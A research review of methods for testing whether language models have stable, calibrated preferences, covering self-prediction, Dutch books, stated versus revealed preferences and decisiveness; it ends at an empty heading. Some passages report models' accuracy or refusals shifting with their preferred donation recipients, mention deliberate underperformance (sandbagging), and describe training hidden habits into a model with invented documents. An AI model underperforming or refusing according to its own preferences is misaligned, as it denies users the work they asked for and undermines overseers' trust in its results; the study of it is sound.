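To test a model's stated confidence in a preference, a researcher should ask how likely the model is to pick the same option in a new conversation. "How confident are you?" is ambiguous because it could also mean "How strong is your preference?" The researcher can adapt the template from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), in which the model sees a question, the options and its earlier answer, then rates the chance that the answer is correct. The same ten bands, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), can be used to rate the chance of repeating a choice. The researcher then repeats the original question in many new conversations, with the options in both orders, and compares how often the model picks the same option with the band it stated.

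Showing the model its earlier choice can make an accurate estimate look overconfident. Suppose a model picks x in 80% of runs and says "80%" after every choice. It will match a randomly selected earlier choice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the stated 80% looks too high. Similarly, a model that repeats its choices 70% of the time on equally close pairs picks its favourite in about 82% of runs. If its stated 90% referred to the favourite, the error is 8 points rather than 20. Asking "In what share of new conversations would you pick x?" without showing an earlier choice avoids the problem.

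In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 196 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. They estimated each model's choice probabilities from ten answers with written reasoning. They then asked the model, without reasoning, to predict its eventual choice and, separately, to solve the dilemma directly. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the direct answers were. Across the benchmark, which includes three other tasks, models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

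The comparison with direct answers is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which heavily penalises a prediction q that is confident and wrong. Suppose a model picks A in 70% of its reasoned answers but in 99% of its direct ones. The direct answers have a divergence of 0.78, while a constant prediction of 50% has one of 0.08. A prompt that only made the model hedge would therefore beat the direct answers and look like self-knowledge. Adding the constant prediction as a baseline would rule out hedging as the explanation.

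Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used stricter controls and reached the opposite conclusion. They ran nine evaluations, each measuring how often models behaved in a certain way, such as abandoning a correct exam answer when a user pushed back. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, then predicted their own rates under different conditions, such as different exam subjects. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

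| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

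A model's predictions fitted its own behaviour barely better than they fitted other models' (0.27 against 0.25). Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar infer that the models have learned a theory of how AI assistants behave but have little knowledge of their own tendencies.

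These were rates of behaviour across many situations, which may be harder to predict than one choice between two stated options. The same control still matters for preferences. Almost any model could predict that GPT-4o would choose the end of a war rather than a museum, so good self-prediction on lopsided pairs shows little self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model should have to predict itself better than another model can with the same information.

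An experiment reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested whether models can report the weights behind their choices when general knowledge can't help them. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose condos, refrigerators and other goods for 100 invented people, each with randomly drawn weights on five attributes. When asked for the weights, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which couldn't have known the random weights. The result shows that a model's report can carry information about its choices, but not that the model observes its own decisions, because training may have stored the weights as facts it could look up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged self-access mixed.

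### Do fitted scores predict the right probabilities?

To test a utility model's calibration, the researcher sets aside a random sample of pairs, fits the utility scores to the rest, and compares the predicted probabilities with how often each option was chosen. The sample should be random because algorithms that mostly select pairs with close scores would leave the confident predictions almost untested.

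Accuracy can't replace this check. The 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o measures only whether the scores pick the right winner. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts 0.70 for a pair. Doubling every score leaves all the predicted winners unchanged but raises this prediction to 0.845. The Brier score for the pair rises from 0.21 to 0.23, and anyone using the scores to judge how firm the preference is would think it firmer than it is.

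Part of any gap between prediction and observation is sampling noise. With n runs per pair, the researcher can remove it on average by subtracting o(1 − o)/(n − 1) from each squared gap, where o is the observed share for that pair.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a utility model predicts 0.70 for 100 pairs about human lives and 100 pairs about household goods, and the language model picks the predicted winner 90% of the time for lives and 50% for goods. The bin's observed share is 0.70, which matches the prediction exactly. Separate reliability diagrams for each topic would reveal both errors. Even perfect calibration on every topic would show only that the scores describe the choices well.

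### Token probabilities and sampled answers

If a language model answers immediately with one letter, it samples that letter from its token probabilities. At temperature 1, the letter's probability should therefore match its frequency in repeated answers, apart from sampling noise, so comparing them mostly checks the setup. They no longer match if the temperature is different or the answer doesn't start with the letter. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the first token may begin a preliminary comment. Wasson and colleagues, who read moral choices from the first token, told the models to reply with only a number. The two valid numbers received between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability on average, so ignoring other tokens lost little.

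The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and several phrases can express the same choice. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent care is still 0.60. A preference test with free-form answers should likewise add up the probabilities of "the kayak", "option A" and any other wording of the same choice.

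Reasoning makes the two readouts diverge. After a model has written out its reasons, the final letter is often nearly certain. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that token probabilities were consistently higher and more concentrated when models wrote out their steps. Suppose seven of ten reasoned answers end with a probability of 0.98 for A and three end with 0.02. Each run looks almost certain, but the overall probability of choosing A is the average across runs, 0.69.

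A researcher should therefore collect three figures for each pair: the token probability without reasoning, how often the model picks each option in sampled answers without reasoning, and how often it does so with reasoning. A gap between the first two points to a measurement problem, while a gap between the two frequencies means reasoning changes the choice. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating the first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

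Another readout is a percentage the model writes in its answer. Dixon compared written percentages with phrase probabilities on 200 market reports, which the model had to label as showing a high or low appetite for risk, a mixed picture or too little information. Phrase probabilities matched the human-checked label 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for written percentages, and their Brier score was 0.144 lower (lower is better). In a separate test where the correct probabilities were known exactly, two small models' phrase probabilities matched them well only after a correction fitted to other cases. Before the correction, the spread of the phrase probabilities did not correlate with the uncertainty of the correct answer.

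That correction has to be fitted to known probabilities, and preferences don't have any. It could be fitted to observed choice frequencies instead, but it would then predict what the model chooses, not what it ought to choose. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which had models estimate the opinions of groups of people, found that token probabilities reflected the models' behaviour but were too concentrated. The percentages the models wrote captured the shape of group opinion but don't necessarily match what the models did. Token probabilities are therefore the better starting point for predicting a model's own choices.

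These comparisons all keep the question fixed, so they don't test whether a value is stable when the wording changes. The invented respondent whose ranking changed when "prefer" became "choose" could be perfectly calibrated under both wordings, so stability has to be tested separately. In Dixon's study, the estimates stayed within a preset margin for 93.8% of paraphrases in one model and 100% in the other. When the evidence came before the definitions instead of after them, the figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%.

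### Betting against a model's probabilities

Researchers can also check probabilities against each other, without knowing any outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this with forecasts of stock returns. They treated each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes money whatever the outcome.

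In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next range, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor can buy a third of a unit of each of the two separate bets and sell a third of a unit of the combined one. The payouts always cancel, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. In general,

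profit = max over stakes b of min over outcomes ω of Σ b_i [1_i(ω) − p_i], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

where p_i is the stated probability of event i, 1_i(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake means selling. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no such profit exists exactly when some probability distribution fits all the statements. The profit is also a distance. Here, a profit of 0.011 means that the model could become coherent by changing each probability by at most 1.1 percentage points.

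Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs. For each pair, they showed the model 60 days of returns, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

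A forecaster that always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated but incoherent. The 14 events consist of seven opposite pairs, so exactly half of them happen every day. But the forecaster would give each of the four ranges a 50% chance, for a total of 200%, and a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of 0.25.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B, the only model tested this way. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its forecasts less coherent, and some of these remarks increased the profit about tenfold. Adding a news headline about the company also reduced coherence. Asking about all 14 events in one question removed nearly all of the incoherence, perhaps because the model could then make its answers add up.

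Averaging up to five answers to each question reduced the model's incoherence only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Most of the incoherence was therefore not random noise, and the model would have scored almost perfectly on a test of repeatability.

### From beliefs to preferences

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) compares de Finetti's theorem with Afriat's theorem on budget choices. Both let a researcher test answers against each other without knowing the truth. The tests are exact, in that answers that pass are sure to fit some probability distribution (de Finetti) or utility function (Afriat), but they don't show whether that distribution or function is a good one. Andrews also proposes describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the descriptions as violations, so the same score would also measure stability under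 paraphrase.

Tests of beliefs and tests of preferences get their rules from different places. Logic alone requires the chances of rain and no rain to add up to 100%, but it doesn't determine how much a model should value peace, given how much it values a museum and a clinic. Tests of preferences therefore need further assumptions, such as transitivity or the quasi-linear utility behind the pricing tests. Beliefs can also be checked against events. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent, but tomorrow's prices will show that she was wrong. Events can't refute a preference in this way, even one that may be alarming, such as a coherent preference for museums over peace.

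Choice probabilities are closely linked to the betting argument if a model draws a ranking at random and follows it for every pair. "x ranks above y" is then an event with a probability, and de Finetti's condition requires that some mixture of rankings fit the choice probabilities. The profit measures their distance from the nearest mixture. No mixture can exactly produce choice probabilities of 0.99 for x over y, 0.99 for y over z and 0.95 for x over z, but the profit is only 0.01.

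The bettor can collect that profit only if one ranking settles all three bets. If the model answers each question in a separate conversation, it may choose x over y, y over z and z over x, so no combination of bets is certain to win. The profit is then still a useful measure of distance from a mixture of rankings, but no one could extract it from the model.

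## Checking consistency scores against what models do

All the tests so far compare a model's answers with each other. A model could pass them all and still behave in ways its answers don't predict. Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they prefer) from revealed preferences (what they choose when they must act on the choice). For a language model, acting can mean carrying out a task, advising a user or refusing to help. Stated preferences that predict such behaviour have what psychologists call predictive validity.

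### How to test the link

The researcher first uses a preference test to rank a set of outcomes. Then, in new conversations that don't mention the ranking, the researcher records how the model behaves when those outcomes are at stake, and correlates the behaviour with the ranking.

The questions and the behavioural test should be in separate conversations, because a model can see what it has already written. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game, and then had them do the task. When both steps took place in one conversation, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (here, going along with other people's views), which is similar to what psychologists find in people. General personality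 questions predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the correlation remained for honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour also varied between conversations, so no earlier answer could have predicted it.

In general, a measure that doesn't repeat well can't correlate strongly with anything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of behaviour)

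A researcher can estimate the reliability of either measure by splitting its data into random halves. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full data is about 2h/(1 + h). The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the data could show even if the true correlation were 1. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.90 for answers and 0.45 for behaviour, the reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.62 and the ceiling is 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.40 then implies a true correlation of about 0.40/0.77, or 0.52.

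Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows that the correlation between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour can fall far below the noise ceiling. The models rated 300 descriptions of their own habits, such as adding disclaimers, 30 times each, and their ratings correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs. People then rated the models' replies to ordinary prompts on the five traits that the descriptions covered. The noise ceilings ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, but the average correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, yet their correlation with the models' self-descriptions on that trait was −0.14.

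These descriptions cover habits rather than preferences, and they compare models with each other rather than outcomes within one model. With only 25 models, the correlation for any one trait has a margin of error of about 0.4. But the study shows that a model can describe itself the same way every time and be wrong.

A weak correlation with behaviour can therefore have two causes. If a model's ranking changes between runs or question formats, the preference is unstable and the noise ceiling is low, so a weak correlation is little evidence about whether the preference affects behaviour. If the ranking and the behaviour both repeat well but still don't correlate, the preference is stable but doesn't affect that behaviour. For example, a person who always chooses jazz over opera might work equally hard with either playing, but her preference would still predict which concert tickets she buys.

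Behaviour also depends on skill, since a model that plans badly in a game with several rounds can make choices that don't serve its own preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by predicting only the final round, when there are no later moves to plan for. Preferences fitted to separate elicitation questions still mispredicted the outcomes. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff and varied by game and model for the partner's payoff and the environment.

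### Principles and dilemmas

Several studies compare the principles that a model endorses with its choices in specific dilemmas. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each in ten paraphrases, then presented related scenarios in separate chats. If P(A) is the share of general answers that favour principle A, and P(A | context) is the share of choices in the scenarios that follow it, then

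deviation = |P(A | context) − P(A)|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

Part of the deviation is sampling noise. If a model follows a principle with probability 0.8 in both settings, and the researcher collects ten answers in each, the average deviation will be about 0.14. The study doesn't subtract the deviation expected from noise alone.

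It also reports the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues infer that context changes GPT-4.1's internal principles more deeply than Gemini's. But they calculate the divergence from the same answers as the deviation, so it contains no extra information about the model's internal reasoning. It mainly gives more weight to changes from near-certainty than the deviation does. One question has a deviation of 0.312 and a divergence of 0.000, but the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

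Some of the deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and steered a car into one pedestrian to spare five. The model chose not to swerve when the car would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from its stated principle, but accepting one death to save five doesn't commit the model to accepting two.

A comparison between two scenarios is more convincing. When GPT-4.1 played a man called Peter, it picked an attractive partner over one with a higher income. When it played a woman called Kate, with the same looks and salary as Peter, it picked the partner with the higher income. It gave compatibility as its reason for the second choice and didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

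Wang and colleagues object that none of these choices are revealed preferences, because the model's control of the car was only hypothetical. On this view, the study compares general statements with specific ones. Every choice a language model makes is text, so a real choice must differ from a hypothetical one in its consequences, and an answer about an imaginary car has none. The results are still useful because they suggest that the general principles a model endorses are a poor guide to its answers about specific cases.

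The size of the gap also depends on whether the model may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap*, by Mahajan and colleagues, compares how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values their choices favour in 3,000 dilemmas, which are also hypothetical. In some conditions, models could also answer "equal" or "depends", but the rankings leave out these answers. The table gives the rank correlation between stated and revealed values, and how strongly that correlation was associated with a model's general capability.

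| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation of stated with revealed values | Association with capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| When stating values | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| In both settings | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

The same model can therefore appear to ignore its stated values or to follow them fairly well. Mahajan and colleagues argue that allowing neutral answers filters out weak preferences and leaves a better ranking. This is plausible, since a forced answer to a close question may depend on little more than the order of the options. But models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about values, so even the model with the fewest neutral answers expressed a preference on only about half of the questions.

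The low correlations in the last row may reflect missing data more than the models' values. Many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left few choices from which to rank 16 values. If this lowered the reliability of the revealed ranking to 0.1, the observed correlation would be only 0.3 even if the stated ranking had a reliability of 0.9 and the two truly matched. Negative correlations are not surprising either, since two unrelated rankings of 16 values have a correlation below −0.26 about one time in six. Ranking the values separately on each half of the dilemmas and comparing the results would show whether the revealed ranking was consistent enough to predict.

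Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding each model's stated ranking to its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few small models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models. If the problem had only been that the models failed to recall their values, the reminder should have helped. It may also be hard to apply a list of 16 values to a dilemma that involves several of them.

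### Choosing a task and then doing it

In their own study, Wang and colleagues require each of 20 models to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then carry it out. In one experiment, the models choose which of two questions to answer, with most questions taken from the website Quora. In another, they choose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the GDPval replies after 300 tokens, but they didn't tell the models this before they chose.

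The models nearly always chose questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they write when given free time. They avoided questions whose asker probably wouldn't welcome an honest answer. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14% of the time. In a third experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They picked the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work of the same length.

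More capable models had fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between the logarithm of the cycle rate and a general capability index was −0.67. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern for stated preferences. But position bias probably explains some of the correlation, because a strong bias can add cycles when each pair appears only once, and the most biased models were often weak.

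The researchers repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias. On the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 across 14 models. The rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). On the occupational tasks, the correlation was −0.25 across 13 models (p = 0.42). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.70 to 0.35, so it remains unclear whether the trend exists for occupational tasks.

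Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for judging whether a model's choices can be exploited or relied on. But position bias confounds the comparison when testing whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences between tasks, so the filtered results are a better guide there.

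The experiments never ask the models only to say which task they would prefer, so they measure how consistent the models' actions are but not whether statements predict those actions. Adding this comparison would be easy. A researcher could ask for a choice in every conversation and have the model do the chosen task in only half of them. If the choices in the two halves agreed as closely as two batches from the same condition, hypothetical questions would be good enough for this purpose, and the models wouldn't need to do the tasks.

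### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A model's preferences could affect how it treats users' tasks, even though it doesn't usually choose those tasks. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked five unnamed models about every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, five times per pair, and used the answers to rank the recipients. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly. Then, in separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models for help. The table shows how each measure correlates with the ranking from pairs.

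| Measure | Correlation, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| Direct ranking of recipients | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advice on which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Fewer refusals to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The advice about pairs matched the preferences more closely than the direct ranking, even though the ranking was meant to measure the same preferences. The wording helps explain this. The preference question was which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world", and the advice question was "Which one should I donate to?" A model that rates one charity as doing more good will name it both times, whether or not it prefers that the charity get the money. The comparison is therefore close to a paraphrase test. The $100,000 question changes the format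 as well, and its correlations are almost as high as those between the two preference measures.

Refusals are better evidence that preferences affect behaviour, because the models refused without being asked to evaluate anything. Slama and colleagues needed more attempts to get an answer when the user asked for advice about recipients that the model ranked low. This is only a correlation, though. A controversial organisation might rank low and also trigger refusals, without the low rank causing them. Comparing equally controversial recipients would help rule this out.

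The effects on performance were far smaller. The user asked for help with a yes/no question about a passage and promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named recipient if the answer was right. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third was less accurate when it ranked the recipient highly, but this was statistically significant on only one of two sets of questions. Two others showed no clear link. Of the two models with the clearest opposite patterns, one refused to answer more often for recipients it ranked low, and the other for recipients it ranked high.

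That model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, despite the correlation of 0.64. The correlation is high because each recipient's accuracy is an average over 9,427 questions, which removes most of the noise that would otherwise hide such a small difference. Studies of behaviour should therefore report the size of an effect as well as the correlation.

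Slama and colleagues found no significant differences on longer tasks that required tools when they compared each model's performance for its five favourite recipients with its performance for its five least favourite. They used 53 general assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges. With five runs per task and recipient, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 4 percentage points for the assistant tasks and 7 for the cybersecurity ones. An effect of less than one point, like the one on reading questions, would have been too small to detect. They also note in a later abstract that they didn't directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

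### A stable preference that doesn't affect effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, has better controls for detecting an effect on effort. They fitted Thurstone scores for seven models in four areas, such as saving people in different countries and enacting different policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the preferences passed transitivity checks. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, supposedly for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won.

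For each comparison, a model wrote two texts from prompts that differed in one respect. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing how the prompts differed.

| Difference between the prompts | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
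| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Without it, the 51.2% might have meant only that every text was already as good as the model could make it. Larger gaps between the scores of the two outcomes didn't produce more wins either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no outcome attached. The preferences didn't noticeably affect the quality of the writing, and instability can't explain this, because these models' rankings predicted new choices well.

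These results don't rule out small effects. Each combination of model and task had about 300 comparisons, so after correction for multiple tests, a model would have needed to win about 59% of them to count as a positive result. The overall average is more precise, but effects in opposite directions, like those Slama and colleagues found on reading questions, would cancel out.

The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would save lives because of an essay, which would explain why they didn't work harder even if they cared about the outcome. They did write worse when an equally fictional sponsor promised to fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, developers train models to avoid helping with harmful requests, and a mention of harm could trigger that training whether or not the model believes the promise. A stronger test would use a reward the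 model receives within the conversation, such as a choice of its next task.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports this for effort on writing tasks, but a preference can do harm without making a model work harder. For example, a model that consistently ranks one country's citizens above another's might write equally good essays whichever group would benefit, but still follow that ranking when it advises where to send aid.

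## Where the measures conflict, and how to choose and report them

The same model can do well on one consistency test and badly on another. In *Incoherent Values?*, Claude Opus 4.6 had both the most monotone curves and the fewest that rose significantly. Some of these conflicts come from noise, but others would remain with unlimited data, because on most tests that reward stable values, some kinds of respondents without stable values also score well. This is easier to see with invented respondents, since we know exactly how they choose.

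### Eight respondents, seven measures

The first respondent below has stable values, and the other seven imitate them in different ways.

- Stable: follows one sensible ranking, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time.
- Coin-flipper: chooses at random.
- Always first: picks whichever option comes first.
- Alphabetical: picks the outcome that comes first in the alphabet.
- Wording-follower: has a different, unrelated ranking for each wording of the question, and follows it without error.
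- Three rankings: draws one of three unrelated rankings at random for every answer.
- Saturated: ranks outcomes by topic alone, with total certainty, and ignores how good each version is.
- Candid: has no preferences and says so when allowed, but flips a coin when forced to choose.

| Respondent | Cyclic triads | Same answer when repeated | Same after paraphrase | Same after new emphasis | Monotone ladders | Calibration error (points) | Decisiveness |
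|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 9% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 38% | 8 | 0.80 |
| Coin-flipper | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% | 40 | 0 |
| Always first | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Alphabetical | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| Wording-follower | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| Three rankings | 17% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 40% | 23 | 0.50 |
| Saturated | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
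| Candid | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% | 0 | 0 |

These are expected values, and each column depends on some assumptions.

Cycles: the researcher asks about each pair once, in one wording, with the options in random order. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives the chance that a triad comes out cyclic as

p(x over y) p(y over z) p(z over x) + p(y over x) p(z over y) p(x over z)

The chance of a cycle is 25% if every probability is one half, and also for the respondent that always picks the first option when the order is random. For the stable respondent it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The respondent with three rankings draws its three answers from one ranking 1/9 of the time, from two rankings 2/3 of the time, and from all three 2/9 of the time. The chances of a cycle in these cases are 0, 1/6 and 1/4, or 1/6 overall.

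When a question is repeated with its options in the same order, two single answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. The respondent with three rankings uses the same ranking both times in a third of cases. Otherwise it uses two unrelated rankings, which agree on half of all pairs, so its answers match 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 67% of the time.

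The paraphrase rewrites both the question and the outcomes, so it changes the wording-follower's ranking and the alphabetical order that the alphabetical respondent follows. The new emphasis is a sentence before the question that praises one option. It doesn't change the wording of the outcomes, so only the wording-follower reacts.

The ladder test compares each of seven rungs with an outside statement twice, once in each order, so a rung can win zero, one or two times. A ladder passes if the number of wins never falls from one rung to the next one up. The stable respondent and the wording-follower both rank the outside statement above three rungs and below four. The respondent with three rankings places it above two rungs in one ranking, four in another and six in the third. With the alphabetical respondent, every rung wins the same number of times because all the rungs begin with the same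 words.

Calibration error is the distance between a respondent's stated chance of repeating its answer and its true repeat rate. The stated chance is 50% for the candid respondent and 90% for all the others.

Decisiveness is the average of |2p − 1| over all pairs, with p averaged over both orders within one wording. The three rankings agree on a quarter of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so decisiveness is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.50.

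In every column, at least one imitation does better than the stable respondent. The saturated respondent does better than the stable one in every column except calibration, where it scores two points worse.

Combining columns helps more. Scoring the ladders in reverse order and subtracting the result from the original score leaves 38% for the stable respondent, 40% for the one with three rankings, 100% for the wording-follower and zero for the other five. Comparing repeats with paraphrases then identifies the wording-follower, which scores 100% on repeats and 50% on paraphrases.

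The respondent with three rankings is the hardest to identify, because a respondent with one ranking and an error rate of 21% would have exactly the same rates of cycles and repeated answers. Telling them apart requires a test for multiple rankings, such as checking strong stochastic transitivity within a fixed prompt and order, as Chawla and colleagues did.

### Comparing models at matched decisiveness

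The general formula for decisiveness is

D = (1/N) Σ |2p(x over y) − 1|

where the sum runs over all N pairs. It is 0 for a respondent that is indifferent between everything and 1 for one that never wavers. Mazeika and colleagues instead report the average share of runs won by the majority option, m, which converts as D = 2m − 1. GPT-4o's 90.3% becomes 0.81, and the 58.8% expected from coin flips becomes 0.18. Decisiveness calculated from raw shares is therefore too high when there are few runs. *Pre-training interventions* uses the probabilities from a fitted Thurstone model instead, over all 124,750 pairs of 500 items.

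Decisiveness is a confounder because it changes most of the other scores. If a respondent has one ranking and is equally firm on every pair, then

repeat rate = (1 + D²)/2 and cycle rate = (1 − D²)/4

Suppose a model picks its preferred option in each pair 80% of the time. It then repeats its answers 68% of the time, and 16% of triads are cyclic. If the researcher halves the temperature, the model picks its preferred option 94% of the time, the repeat rate rises to 89% and the cycle rate falls to 6%. The model looks much more coherent, although its ranking is the same.

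Differences in preference strength complicate the claim that more capable models have better-ordered preferences. On the Quora questions, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer cycles but also stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51). Stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even if the underlying order is no better. The same problem affects the two single-ranking tests that Wasson and colleagues used. Both tests require the same kind of order and differ only in how much error they allow, so the drop from 36 passing sets to 8 on the stricter test reflects a lack of decisiveness rather than a lack of order.

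We can control for this by calculating the cycle rate that a single ranking would produce at the same decisiveness. Suppose model P has a decisiveness of 0.80 and a cycle rate of 12%, and model Q has a decisiveness of 0.60 and a cycle rate of 16%. If all pairs are equally firm, a single ranking predicts 9% for P and 16% for Q. Q has more cycles, but noise explains all of them. Noise leaves three percentage points of P's cycle rate unexplained, which is the excess we would see if about one triad in 20 had a cycle in its majority choices.

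When pairs differ in firmness, as real ones do, the researcher can keep each pair's value of |2p − 1|, set the direction of every preference to match the best-fitting ranking, and apply the cycle formula to each triad. Fitted probabilities are safer than raw shares here, because raw shares exaggerate firmness and make the predicted cycle rate too low.

If both models answer with a single letter and the researcher can read its probability, a second way is to divide the more decisive model's log-odds by a constant that makes the two decisiveness scores equal, then compare the other measures. The division has the same effect as raising that model's temperature. For example, dividing by 1.58 turns a choice probability of 0.90 into 0.80. A third way is to compare the models only on pairs where they are about equally decisive, though these pairs may be unusual.

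Matching models on decisiveness is wrong when decisiveness is itself the result of interest. *Pre-training interventions* trained Qwen3 14B on invented documents to give it hidden habits, such as a strong concern for animals, and its decisiveness fell from 0.65 to 0.33. Matching on decisiveness would hide this drop. The study instead compared two ways of teaching Qwen3 14B false facts at the point where the model believed them about equally (84% and 82%), and found a decisiveness of 0.33 for one method and 0.60 for the other. Without that match, the second method might have seemed less damaging only because it had taught the model less.

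### What raises one score and lowers another

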